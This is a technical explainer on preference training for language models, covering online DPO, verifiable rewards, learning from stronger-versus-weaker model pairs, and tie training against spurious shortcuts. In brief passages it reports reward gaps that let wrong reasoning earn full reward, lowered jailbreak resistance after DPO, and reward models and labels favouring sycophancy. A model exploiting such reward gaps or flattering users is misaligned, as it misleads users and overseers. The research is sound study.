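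Iterative DPO does the same in a few large rounds, usually with the latest policy as the new reference model. Pang and colleagues' reasoning method is one example. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) points out that most methods described as online are only partly online in this way, since they gather data in batches and may mix in older responses. Unlike plain DPO, both versions need a reward model or a judge, but neither needs PPO's value model.

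Fresh pairs let the judge compare the untested response C with A. Once the policy writes C 90% of the time and A 9% of the time, about one pair of samples in six contains one of each (2 × 0.9 × 0.09 ≈ 0.16). If the judge prefers A, training makes C less likely. Kim and colleagues add that updating the reference model and the data together moves later rounds towards better responses than those in the first dataset.

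The correction depends on the judge's accuracy. As the policy changes, its responses drift away from those the reward model learned from, and Tang and colleagues saw their preference model lose accuracy over the course of an online run. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which uses small models as labellers, warns that its method may do worse online than offline unless the labeller keeps learning from the new responses. The correction is also limited by what the policy can produce, since if all the samples are poor, the chosen one is only the least bad. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes online preference training as reshaping what a model already does rather than greatly extending it.

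### Rewards from automatic checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the learned reward model with a program that checks the outcome of each task the model attempts. The result of the check is the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this, compares responses to the same prompt with one another, so it doesn't need the value model that PPO uses.

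Suppose a model answers the question about the discounted coat four times, with "$50", "$50", "$48" and "$60", and the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that compares each response's reward with the average of the other three. A right answer gets 1 − 1/3 = +0.67 and a wrong one gets 0 − 2/3 = −0.67, so training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all four answers are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the trainer discards the group.

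Here the $48 answer gets no reward for a friendly tone, and if the model shifts toward new responses, the program checks those too. But the program doesn't check the reasoning, so a response that uses a false rule and still reaches "$50" gets full reward.

Most requests also have no answer key. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that even in mathematics and programming, a developer has to decide whether to reward style, consistency or brevity as well as correctness. For open-ended tasks, some teams now use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. An LLM judge marks each criterion, and a program combines the marks into a reward. The judge's errors then affect the reward again, though the judge is answering narrower questions than "which response is better?"

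### Pair-based training in 2026 pipelines

DPO remains a standard step in openly published training recipes. *WildTrace* (2026), an October paper on detecting training data, describes the typical sequence as SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The November guide *What Broke & Why* also puts preference training between SFT and reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 follows that order, while *Apertus 1.5* puts DPO last. These sources aren't good evidence about the strongest commercial models, which may be trained quite differently.

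Some teams have moved the preference stage online. *Rufus-Air* (September 2026), a recipe built on open data, uses reinforcement learning against a reward model to improve answers to open-ended requests that no program can check. It uses this instead of DPO so that the reward acts on the model's own responses. It takes only the prompts from Anthropic's dialogue dataset, not the chosen and rejected replies. The reward model is ready-made, and the recipe adds a penalty for overlong responses because length is still a concern in online training.

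JetBrains, which makes programming tools, trained Mellum 2 without a preference stage. The model specialises in software engineering and has 12 billion parameters, of which it uses 2.5 billion for each token. After SFT, it went straight to reinforcement learning on about 260,000 prompts covering code, mathematics, tool use, instruction following, reasoning and knowledge. For some code tasks, the reward was the share of tests that the program passed. Kojic and colleagues explain that every prompt could be checked automatically and unambiguously, so they did not need a reward model whose noise might obscure the useful signal.

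That argument counts against RLHF's reward model, not against DPO, which has none. It also holds only because they chose prompts with checkable answers, but their checking system still includes an LLM judge for free-form outputs, and for safety they relied on example refusals in the SFT data. They kept multiple-choice questions to a small share of the prompts because they had seen that too many could make the model worse at following instructions.

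## Learning from the gap between a stronger and a weaker model (2025 onward)

Judges, answer keys and fresh samples all add to the cost of preference data. A much cheaper method has one model write every chosen response and a smaller model from the same family write every rejected one. The larger model's response counts as better without anyone comparing the two. This data can improve a model that already outperforms both of the models that wrote the responses.

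Geng and colleagues call this idea the delta learning hypothesis. They propose that for some preference pairs, the chosen response is no better than what the model can already write, so SFT on it doesn't help and may do harm, but preference training on the pair makes the model better than the chosen response. In their view, the model learns from the quality delta, the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. In the bold-headings experiment, for example, a model that already used about six headings wrote more after it was trained to prefer three over two. The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, not that every pair with a quality delta has this effect.

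### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Each input is a list of random numbers, and its correct label is yes or no, depending on which side of a boundary it falls. A "student" classifier trains on the labels of two "teachers", with the better teacher's label as the chosen response and the worse teacher's as the rejected one.

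With two numbers per input, one can draw each classifier as an arrow pointing towards the side it labels "yes". Its accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the true one. At 0 degrees it is always right, and at 90 degrees it is right half the time. Suppose the true arrow is (1, 0), pointing right, and the others all point too far upwards:

| Classifier | Angle above the true arrow | Arrow | Accuracy |
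| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student | 30° | (0.87, 0.50) | 83% |
| Better teacher | 60° | (0.50, 0.87) | 67% |
| Worse teacher | 90° | (0, 1) | 50% |

Imitation adds the better teacher's arrow to the student's. The result is (1.37, 1.37), at 45 degrees, and accuracy falls to 75%. Preference training adds the better teacher's arrow and subtracts the worse teacher's. The difference between them is (0.50, −0.13), so the student moves to (1.37, 0.37), at 15 degrees, and accuracy rises to 92%. Both teachers point too far upwards, and the subtraction cancels most of that shared error.

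After nearly four such additions, the student's arrow points in exactly the right direction. With many more, it overshoots and approaches the direction of the difference itself, which is 15 degrees too low.

Adding the difference can also make the student less accurate. If the student is 30 degrees below the true arrow, the better teacher is 60 degrees below it, and the worse teacher is still 90 degrees above it, all three accuracies are the same as before, but the difference is now (0.50, −1.87). Adding it moves the student to 60 degrees below the true arrow and lowers its accuracy from 83% to 67%, because the difference points mostly in the direction of the student's own error.

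Geng and colleagues show that this is rare when inputs have many dimensions, because errors in random directions seldom align. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Language models have far more parameters than that, but their errors are not random. For example, two models from the same family may differ systematically in how often they use headings.

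### Better models from weaker data

To test the hypothesis on language models, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model rated above 1,100 Elo points on Chatbot Arena. The best remaining model, Vicuna-33B, was rated 1,091, below both Llama 3 models they then trained. The table gives averages over eight tests.

| Model | Before | SFT on the chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
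| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The harm from SFT is much clearer than the gain from DPO. SFT cut the larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.9% to 8.9%, while DPO raised it to 26.3%. More than half of DPO's average gain for that model came from one test, IFEval. GPT-4 had scored the responses in UltraFeedback, so the experiment still relied on a strong model's judgments even though it excluded strong models' responses.

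Another experiment removed the judge as well. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to 50,000 prompts over those of the 3B model, which raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. Training on the reversed pairs instead lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. The gain is tiny, but the drop with reversed pairs suggests that the gain came from the direction of the preference and not from DPO training in general.

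### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

The preference pairs for Tülu 3 came from a pool of models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scored the responses for about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but had two small models write all the responses. Generating them took about 6% of the original computation. The study averaged results over eleven tests.

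| Preference pairs | Chosen model's own average | Tülu-3-8B-SFT after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

The 0.4-point lead over the original pairs means little, especially since the researchers kept the best of several settings and five random seeds. (The Tülu 3 team had also picked its best seed.) But matching the original pairs is still remarkable given the difference in cost. The results were also nearly equal for OLMo-2-7B-SFT, whose score rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the small models' pairs and to 54.8 with its own preference data.

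A model that is weaker on average may still be stronger on some tests. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 63.1 on MATH and Tülu-3-8B-SFT scores 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 42.6 after DPO could have come from a better teacher. The smallest pair is a cleaner example, because Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores 66.2% on GSM8K, below Tülu's 76.0%. Training Tülu to prefer its responses to those of the 0.5B model still raised Tülu's score to 79.8%.

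Model size was a decent guide to which response was better. Choosing the larger model's response matched GPT-4o's judgement on 80.5% of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, and relabelling those pairs with GPT-4o gave a slightly lower average score, 62.9. The chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 776, so the pairs did not simply favour length. These length averages may be misleading, though, because the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit.

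To test how large the quality gap must be, the researchers trained on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Once the chosen responses were as good as the student's own, making them better helped little. DPO with the 3B model's responses as the chosen responses beat SFT on the 72B model's responses.

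Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fell during training, a pattern known as likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that this harms the student more when even the rejected response is much better than what the student would write, because training then makes good responses less likely.

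The idea seems to carry over to reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that SFT on solutions from the small model s1-7B made their model worse, but DPO using those solutions as the chosen responses improved it.

Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average on six safety tests fell from 93.2 to 85.5 after training on the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, and to 87.3 after training on the original pairs. With the Qwen pairs, the average on refusing unsafe requests hardly changed. Nearly all of the drop was in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, where the average fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so the chosen responses came from the model that was worse on this trait. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 3B is harder to jailbreak than the 1B model, and training on their pairs also lowered resistance, to 82.0. Still,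 labelling by size favours whatever the larger model does more often, which may include agreeing with users.

### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI used the recipe in a full-scale release, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). In every preference pair for its reasoning model, the chosen solution came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. Too few openly available models wrote out long reasoning at the time to use the standard method, in which a judge compares responses from a pool of models. The team used ten tests to compare DPO with imitation on a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model.

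| Model | Average |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected responses | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 |
| The same, after more SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 |
| The same, after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

Further imitation lowered all ten scores. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it cut the score from 67.0 to 55.1, while DPO raised it to 72.6.

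Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the chosen responses were weaker than the data the model had already learned from. But Qwen3 32B outscores the student by 13 points, so the student was not learning from two weaker models. The result supports the narrower claim that a model can still learn from pairs when imitating the chosen responses makes it worse. Imitation may also have failed because much of the model's earlier SFT data came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, so it had to switch to a different model's way of writing.

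A separate test compared DPO with reinforcement learning and combined the two.

| Training | Average |
| --- | --- |
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points, reinforcement learning alone added 1.8, and the two together added 4.0, so the two stages mostly improved different things. Each figure comes from one evaluation run. The benefit of starting from DPO varied by task. The DPO model kept its lead on AlpacaEval throughout reinforcement learning, but on Omega, a mathematics test that the reinforcement learning targeted directly, models with and without DPO ended with about the same score.

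DPO lowered the 7B model's MATH score from 94.4 to 92.4. The scores are averages of three runs, and repeated runs on MATH typically differ by only a quarter of a point, so the drop is real. Scores on MMLU and two other tests fell by less than half a point. But DPO raised scores on harder mathematics, from 69.6 to 74.6 on AIME 2024 and from 57.6 to 62.7 on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning later raised the 7B model's MATH score to 95.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the MATH score rose slightly after DPO, from 95.6 to 95.9, so the recipe does not always reduce accuracy on easier problems.

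Ettinger and colleagues argue that DPO widened the range of problems the model could solve, rather than only making it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Their evidence is that the DPO model did better when given up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem. This is suggestive, but 32 attempts are too few to distinguish a wider range from better reliability. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 81%, even though the model could already solve the problem sometimes. Thousands of attempts per problem would be a better test, ideally on more than the 60 problems in the two AIME sets.

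In experiments with Olmo 3 Instruct, scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while scores on AIME 2024 kept improving beyond that. The team therefore treated dataset size as a setting to tune.

### Predicting the label from style

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point to a weakness of using two fixed models. The models differ consistently in style as well as quality, so a student can learn to prefer the stronger model's style without learning what makes its answers better.

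Their formula gives the accuracy of guessing the label from a single feature. Suppose the stronger model uses headings in a share p of its responses and the weaker model in a share q. Someone who sees only whether each response has headings guesses that the one with headings is the chosen one, and tosses a coin if both or neither have them. The guess is right whenever only the chosen response has headings, and in half of the ties:

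accuracy = p(1 − q) + ½ · [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + ½ · (p − q)

If p is 80% and q is 30%, only the chosen response has headings in 56% of pairs, and the two responses tie in 38%. Counting half of the ties as correct guesses, the guess is right 56% + 19% = 75% of the time. If the weaker model uses headings more often, one guesses that the response without headings is the chosen one, and the formula uses the absolute difference between p and q.

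Curci and colleagues assume that the two models use headings independently of each other, but the result holds without that assumption. The share of pairs in which only the chosen response has headings, minus the share in which only the rejected one does, is always p − q.

Collecting more pairs from the same two models leaves the 75% unchanged. Averaging over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. Suppose the stronger model uses headings in 80% of its mathematics answers and 30% of its chat answers, while the weaker model uses them in 30% and 80%. If the prompts are split equally between mathematics and chat, both models use headings 55% of the time, and the formula gives 50%, no better than chance. But a student that can tell mathematics from chat can still use headings to pick the stronger model's answer 75% of the time.

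When the responses come from a pool of models, the gap p − q varies from pair to pair, and the average gap is what matters. The average is zero if models that use many headings are chosen and rejected equally often, but not if better models generally use more headings.

The chosen and rejected responses in real pairs can be very easy to tell apart. The researchers trained a classifier to separate them on GSM8K problems using only eleven formatting features, such as bullet points and boxed answers. Given a random chosen response and a random rejected one, it ranked the chosen one higher 83% of the time for two OLMo 2 models and essentially always for another pair of models. Length was also a strong clue. Qwen3-4B wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3-0.6B, while the chosen response was longer in only 55% of pairs in an existing dataset with many writers and a judge.

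### A varied pool against fixed pairs

That existing dataset was made for OLMo2-1B-SFT. Curci and colleagues kept its prompts but replaced its responses with ones from five fixed pairs of models, then trained several student models on each version. They also built a pool of nine models that wrote responses, without using a judge. Each table cell shows the change in average score, over four tests for OLMo 2 and seven for the other student models.

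| Student | Original pool with judge | Fixed pairs, average of five | Nine writers, no judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | +4.80 | −0.14 | not reported |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B-IT | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

For OLMo2-1B-SFT, the results of the five pairs ranged from −0.88 to +0.67, so no pair came close to the original dataset.

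The evidence that style caused the shortfall is less direct. During training, students ranked the fixed pairs correctly about 27 percentage points more often than the original pairs, yet did worse on the tests. That is consistent with learning an easy shortcut. But Qwen3 32B is also far better than Qwen3 0.6B, and a large difference in quality would also make the pairs easy to rank. The researchers did not retrain with the stylistic differences removed because they considered this impractical for such a varied dataset. OLMo2-1B-SFT did worse when trained on responses from the two OLMo 2 model pairs, in which the chosen response was longer slightly less than half the time, than on responses from the Qwen3 pairs.

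The nine-writer pool was meant to isolate the effect of variety. It closed at most two fifths of the gap between fixed pairs and the original dataset, and much of its gain came from IFEval. Curci and colleagues had ranked the writers by their scores on three tests, including IFEval, because parameter counts don't compare well across model families. The chosen responses may therefore have followed instructions better regardless of the pool's variety.

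A less prominent result avoids this problem. Mixing only the models from the fixed pairs, while still labelling by model size, improved the four students by 0.79, 1.21, 0.11 and 0.49 points, in the order of the table. Three of them gained 0.2 to 0.4 points more than with the average fixed pair, and Qwen1.5-4B-Chat gained slightly less. Variety alone seems to help only a little, and most of the original dataset's advantage probably comes from its judge or its particular responses.

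### Why the results disagree

Results for finished chat models almost entirely agree. Geng and colleagues gained 0.4 points by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a fixed pair, well within the range that Curci and colleagues report. Results conflict for models that have been through SFT only. Fixed pairs added 6.2 points to Tülu-3-8B-SFT and 5.0 to OLMo-2-7B-SFT, as much as judged pools did, but added nothing to OLMo2-1B-SFT.

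Size is the most obvious difference, and a model with one billion parameters may pick up style more easily than substance. Curci and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the Qwen3-4B and 0.6B pairs, and their scores changed by −2.99, −0.71 and +0.76 points. But all three were chat models that gained less than two points even from the judged pool, so these results don't show whether size explains the difference.

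The two studies also used different models to write the responses. Curci and colleagues tried five pairs, but not Geng and colleagues' best one, Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B. In that pair, the chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones, while in the Qwen3 pairs they were usually longer. According to Curci and colleagues' formula, the danger depends on the stylistic gap between the two models in a pair, so some fixed pairs should be much safer than others.

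Training settings could explain some of the rest. Curci and colleagues found that learning rates suited to the original dataset badly damaged models trained on fixed pairs. They extended their search to lower rates, but some of the reported runs used the original range. They also trained for a fixed 1,000 steps, or 128,000 pairs, whereas Geng and colleagues tuned the number of pairs and kept the best of five seeds, which will have raised their scores somewhat. The choice of tests matters less. Curci and colleagues used no chat test, and AlpacaEval, which is one, supplied about a third of Tülu's 6.2-point gain. Without AlpacaEval, the gain is still 4.4 points, compared with 4.3 for the original Tülu 3 pairs.

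The Olmo 3 team ran a comparison of their own while developing the 7B Instruct model. These averages cover nine tests.

| Preference data | Average |
| --- | --- |
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 dataset, many writers and a judge | 55.5 |
| The same method with newer writers and a newer judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak writers added and the worst response rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
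| The last two combined | 60.4 |

Here a fixed pair beat the kind of judged pool that did so well in Curci and colleagues' experiments. Better writers and a better judge did not help until the team deliberately made the rejected responses worse, which supports Geng and colleagues' emphasis on the gap. Combining the fixed pair with the judged pool worked best, so the pool added something the pair lacked. But more than two thirds of the improvement over the fixed pair alone came from one reasoning test, BigBench Hard.

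Nobody has yet trained OLMo2-1B-SFT and Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the same sets of pairs with equally careful tuning. Doing so would separate the effect of the student model from that of the data. In the meantime, a developer can count headings, lists and tokens in the chosen and rejected responses before training. The Olmo 3 team found that the larger model's responses in their pairs tended to be longer, so they limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat portion of the Instruct data. This lowered some mathematics scores after DPO, but the less verbose model ended up stronger after reinforcement learning.

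## Shortcuts that predict which response was chosen (2024 onward)

Headings and length are the easiest shortcuts to count, but there are others. The DPO loss falls whenever the model gets better at separating chosen responses from rejected ones, so any feature that separates them can lower the loss, whether or not it was the reason for the choice. Suppose labellers always choose the correct answer. If correct answers also cite sources more often than wrong ones, the model can lower its loss by favouring citations.

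Citing sources is then a spurious feature: it predicts which response was chosen without making that response better. The separate reward models used in RLHF also rely on spurious features. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists wordiness, an agreeable tone and sycophancy among them.

### How a spurious feature gains weight

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studies these shortcuts in a log-linear model. Each response has a list of feature values, and the model has one weight per feature. The log-probability of a response is the weighted sum of its features, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Causal features determine how good a response is, while spurious features only correlate with the causal ones or with the labels.

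Take one feature of each kind. Let c be the chosen response's causal feature minus the rejected one's, and let s be the same difference for the spurious feature. Training changes the two weights, and a and b are those changes multiplied by β. The margin is then a·c + b·s. If margins are small, the loss is lowest when

a · avg(c²) + b · avg(c·s) = 2 · avg(c)

a · avg(c·s) + b · avg(s²) = 2 · avg(s)

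Here "avg" is the average over all pairs. Solving for the spurious weight gives

b = 2 · [avg(s) · avg(c²) − avg(c·s) · avg(c)] / [avg(c²) · avg(s²) − avg(c·s)²]

A spurious feature can gain weight through a difference in averages, avg(s). If chosen responses cite sources more often than rejected ones, avg(s) is positive and b rises from the first update. Even when avg(s) is zero, the feature can gain weight through its correlation with the causal feature, avg(c·s). Because of the minus sign, a positive correlation lowers b, which counteracts a positive avg(s) and on its own would make the model penalise citations.

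### When a wrong answer cites sources

Suppose every pair has one correct and one wrong answer, and the labeller always chooses the correct one. Only one answer in each pair cites sources, and in 90% of pairs that is the correct answer. The model's only measure of correctness is a rough internal check, which picks the correct answer in 80% of pairs.

Let c be +1 when the check favours the chosen answer and −1 when it favours the rejected one, and define s in the same way for citations. Then avg(c) is 0.6 and avg(s) is 0.8. If the check and the citations go wrong independently, avg(c·s) is 0.48. Both squares average 1, so the equations are

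a + 0.48b = 1.2

0.48a + b = 1.6

The solution is a = 0.56 and b = 1.33, so citations get more than twice the weight of the check. (These margins are too large for the approximation to be accurate. The exact minimum is at 1.39 and 2.20, which still puts citations ahead.)

Suppose the wrong answer in a pair cites sources and the correct one doesn't. Even if the check favours the correct answer, its margin over the wrong one is 0.56 − 1.33 = −0.77. The implicit rewards therefore give the correct answer a 32% chance of being preferred.

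If the check were always right, avg(c) would be 1, avg(c·s) would be 0.8, and b would be zero. Moya and colleagues prove that b is nonzero unless the terms cancel in this way, which they treat as a rare coincidence. But the terms also cancel in a standard case, where labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and depend only on the causal features, and the model can measure those features exactly. In that case, the true scores already minimise the loss. So a shortcut gains lasting weight only if one of these conditions fails or training stops before the early push towards citations has faded. For example, correctness may be hard for the model to measure, or labellers may like citations for their own sake.

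### More data from the same source

Since citations outweigh the check in the example, the model always ranks the answer with citations higher. Its accuracy depends entirely on how citations are distributed:

| Test pairs | Trained model | Rough check alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The correct answer has the citations in 90% of pairs | 90% | 80% |
| The correct answer has them in 50% | 50% | 80% |
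| The correct answer has them in 10% | 10% | 80% |

A developer who tests on held-out original pairs sees only the top row, where the shortcut looks like an improvement.

Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help, because the formula for b contains averages but not the number of pairs. A larger dataset only brings the learned weight closer to 1.33. Moya and colleagues divide the error on new data into a part caused by having too few pairs, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and a part caused by the changed correlation, which doesn't shrink.

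They checked this with a small neural network whose inputs mixed the causal and spurious features. They trained it on pairs where the two agreed, then tested it on pairs where they conflicted. Accuracy stayed near 25%, well below chance, whether the training set had 2,000 pairs or 128,000.

They also tested a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on a synthetic task in which it had to choose the better of two hotels for a user. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the right choice. Seven other details, such as the building's age, lobby size and street number, were irrelevant but correlated almost perfectly with quality in the 5,000 training pairs. After DPO, the model chose correctly on 92% of new pairs from the same source. Its accuracy fell to 74% when the researchers removed the correlation and to 64% when they reversed it. Guessing would score 50%, so the model had learned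 something about the relevant details, but it also relied heavily on the irrelevant ones.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compared SFT, DPO and KTO (which learns from single responses marked good or bad) on mathematics, instruction following and questions about documents. Raising the level of spurious correlation in the data from 10% to 90% often, but not always, made the models worse.

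### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues' remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in their spurious features. Either response is equally likely to be marked as chosen. The DPO loss function stays the same.

When ties are labelled at random, any nonzero margin raises the average loss. If the model has a margin of 2 in favour of one response, the loss is 0.13 when the random label agrees and 2.13 when it disagrees, for an average of 1.13. With a margin of zero, the loss is always 0.69. Training therefore pushes margins on ties towards zero. The causal features are equal in a tie and contribute nothing to its margin, so training reduces the margin by changing the weights on the spurious features.

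When the two kinds of feature are uncorrelated, the formula for the reduction is

new spurious weight / old spurious weight = α / (α + (1 − α) · k)

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the data, and k is the average squared difference in the spurious feature among ties divided by the same average among ordinary pairs. If 30% of the pairs are ties, the weight shrinks to 32% of its former size when k is 5, but only to 70% when k is 1. Ties therefore work better when their responses differ sharply in the spurious feature.

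In the citation example, making half of the pairs ties raises the weight on the check from 0.56 to 0.92 and lowers the weight on citations from 1.33 to 0.58. Accuracy is then 80% in all three rows of the table. On pairs from the original source, this is 10 percentage points lower than before, because citations were good evidence there. Whether using ties is worthwhile depends on how likely the correlation is to change.

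In the hotel experiment, tie training had almost no such drawback. The researchers added near-ties, pairs of hotels of almost equal quality, until they made up 30% of the data. In one version, the irrelevant details followed quality as usual, so they differed little between tied hotels. In the other version, one hotel in each tie had the best possible values for those details and the other had the worst.

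| Training | Same correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| DPO with low-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| DPO with high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The ties were added to the original 5,000 pairs, so both tie-trained models also had more training data. The extra data can't explain why high-contrast ties did better on the reversed test, since both versions used the same number of ties. In separate runs, making 10% of the data ties raised accuracy on the reversed test by 11.4 points, about half the gain from making 50% of it ties. The model trained on high-contrast ties did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed, which is puzzling because a smaller weight on the irrelevant details would not by itself produce that order.

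To build ties, a developer has to recognise when two responses are equally good. A developer who knows the shortcut can edit it directly, for instance by adding citations to one copy of an answer. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the research, argues that ties also weaken shortcuts nobody has thought of, as long as the responses in some ties happen to differ in them. The post contrasts ties with pairs aimed at a particular shortcut, such as a correct answer without citations chosen over a wrong one with them. Aimed pairs have more effect per example, but developers can build them only for shortcuts they can name and measure. The claim about unnamed shortcuts follows from the theory, but the hotel experiment didn't test it, because the researchers chose the irrelevant details themselves.

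A reader of the post objected that nobody can observe true quality, so a careful reviewer might judge two answers equally good even if one is worse. The reply was that tie training can't improve on the best judgement available, though it can still make the model rely less on features that fool a hurried labeller but not a careful one.

### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties help much more than others. Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already gives both responses the same implicit reward. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore train a model on the ordinary pairs first, compute its margin m on every candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction. They then train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

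Under their assumptions about how the ties vary, the expected benefit of a tie with margin m is proportional to m · tanh(m/2), where tanh(m/2) rises from 0 towards 1 as m grows. A tie with a margin of 2 therefore helps about 76 times as much as one with a margin of 0.2. A larger margin makes the push stronger and also suggests that the two responses differ in a feature the model relies on.

The researchers compared this selection with random selection on a new version of the hotel task and on an emoji task. For the emoji task, they took pairs in which a safe response was chosen over an unsafe one and inserted emojis, usually more in the safe response. To make a tie, they paired a safe response with a copy of itself without emojis. The table gives accuracy after they reversed the correlation.

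| Ties added | Hotels | Emojis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.1% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. A more compute-intensive method, which estimates each tie's effect from gradients, did about as well on hotels and slightly worse on emojis.

Ranking by margin requires no knowledge of the shortcut, but to build these candidates the researchers had to know which hotel details were irrelevant and that emojis were the problem. The method could also go wrong if an edit changes the quality of a response. If the model correctly gives that pair a large margin, selection would favour a pair wrongly labelled a tie, and training would teach the model to ignore a real difference. Edits to natural data are less clean than removing an emoji, so a developer would need to inspect the selected pairs.

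### Changing facts without changing style

*Style-Debiased DPO* aims to help a model recall facts from documents it has recently trained on. In its style-only pairs, the model's own answer states the same fact as the reference answer, so the pairs are in effect ties. Tie training would label them at random, whereas this method swaps their labels to cancel the average difference in style.

The researchers tested style-debiased DPO on AToKE, a set of questions about facts that change over time, such as which football club someone played for in a given year. After training on text about these facts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 88.5% of the questions correctly. Ordinary DPO lowered accuracy to 73.8%, because the rejected answer was factually right in 85% of the pairs and training made it less likely. Style-debiased DPO raised accuracy to 98.2%. These results come from single runs, but two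 other base models showed the same pattern.

The gain was smaller on QuALITY, a test in which the model had to answer questions about long stories from memory. Accuracy rose from 56.2% to 59.2% at the best point in training, while no ordinary DPO run got above 56.8%. Over three runs, the best scores averaged 58.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. SamPO, which corrects only for length, reached 57.3%.

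The model's style still changed on QuALITY. Before the preference stage, it answered without reasoning. Afterwards, it wrote about 200 words, giving its reasons before its answer, while the SamPO model wrote two words. Some of the gain may therefore come from reasoning before answering rather than from better recall.

A developer can use this method without naming any feature of style, but needs reference answers and a judge that can reliably compare facts. On the multiple-choice pairs from QuALITY, the judge marked about 11% of the model's answers as wrong when given only the two answers, and about 33% when also given the story. Each error the judge misses leads to a swapped pair, which trains the model towards the wrong answer.

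Unlike swapped labels, random labels work even when the style difference isn't the same in factual and style-only pairs, but they only reduce the reliance on style. Even if the average style difference is cancelled, training can still increase the weight on style because style correlates with factual accuracy.

### When nobody knows the shortcut

Recommendation systems have shortcuts that are hard to edit out of a response. In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that DPO made a language model recommend popular items more often and obscure ones even less. Popularity predicts what people clicked on, as do seasons, sales and events such as the COVID-19 lockdowns, but these patterns change.

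Their method, CausalDPO, groups training examples by the model's internal representations of them, without labels for popularity or season. It adds a penalty to the DPO loss when the model's behaviour differs between groups, which favours preferences that hold in all of them. It improved recommendation scores by an average of 17.17% across four kinds of change between training and test data.

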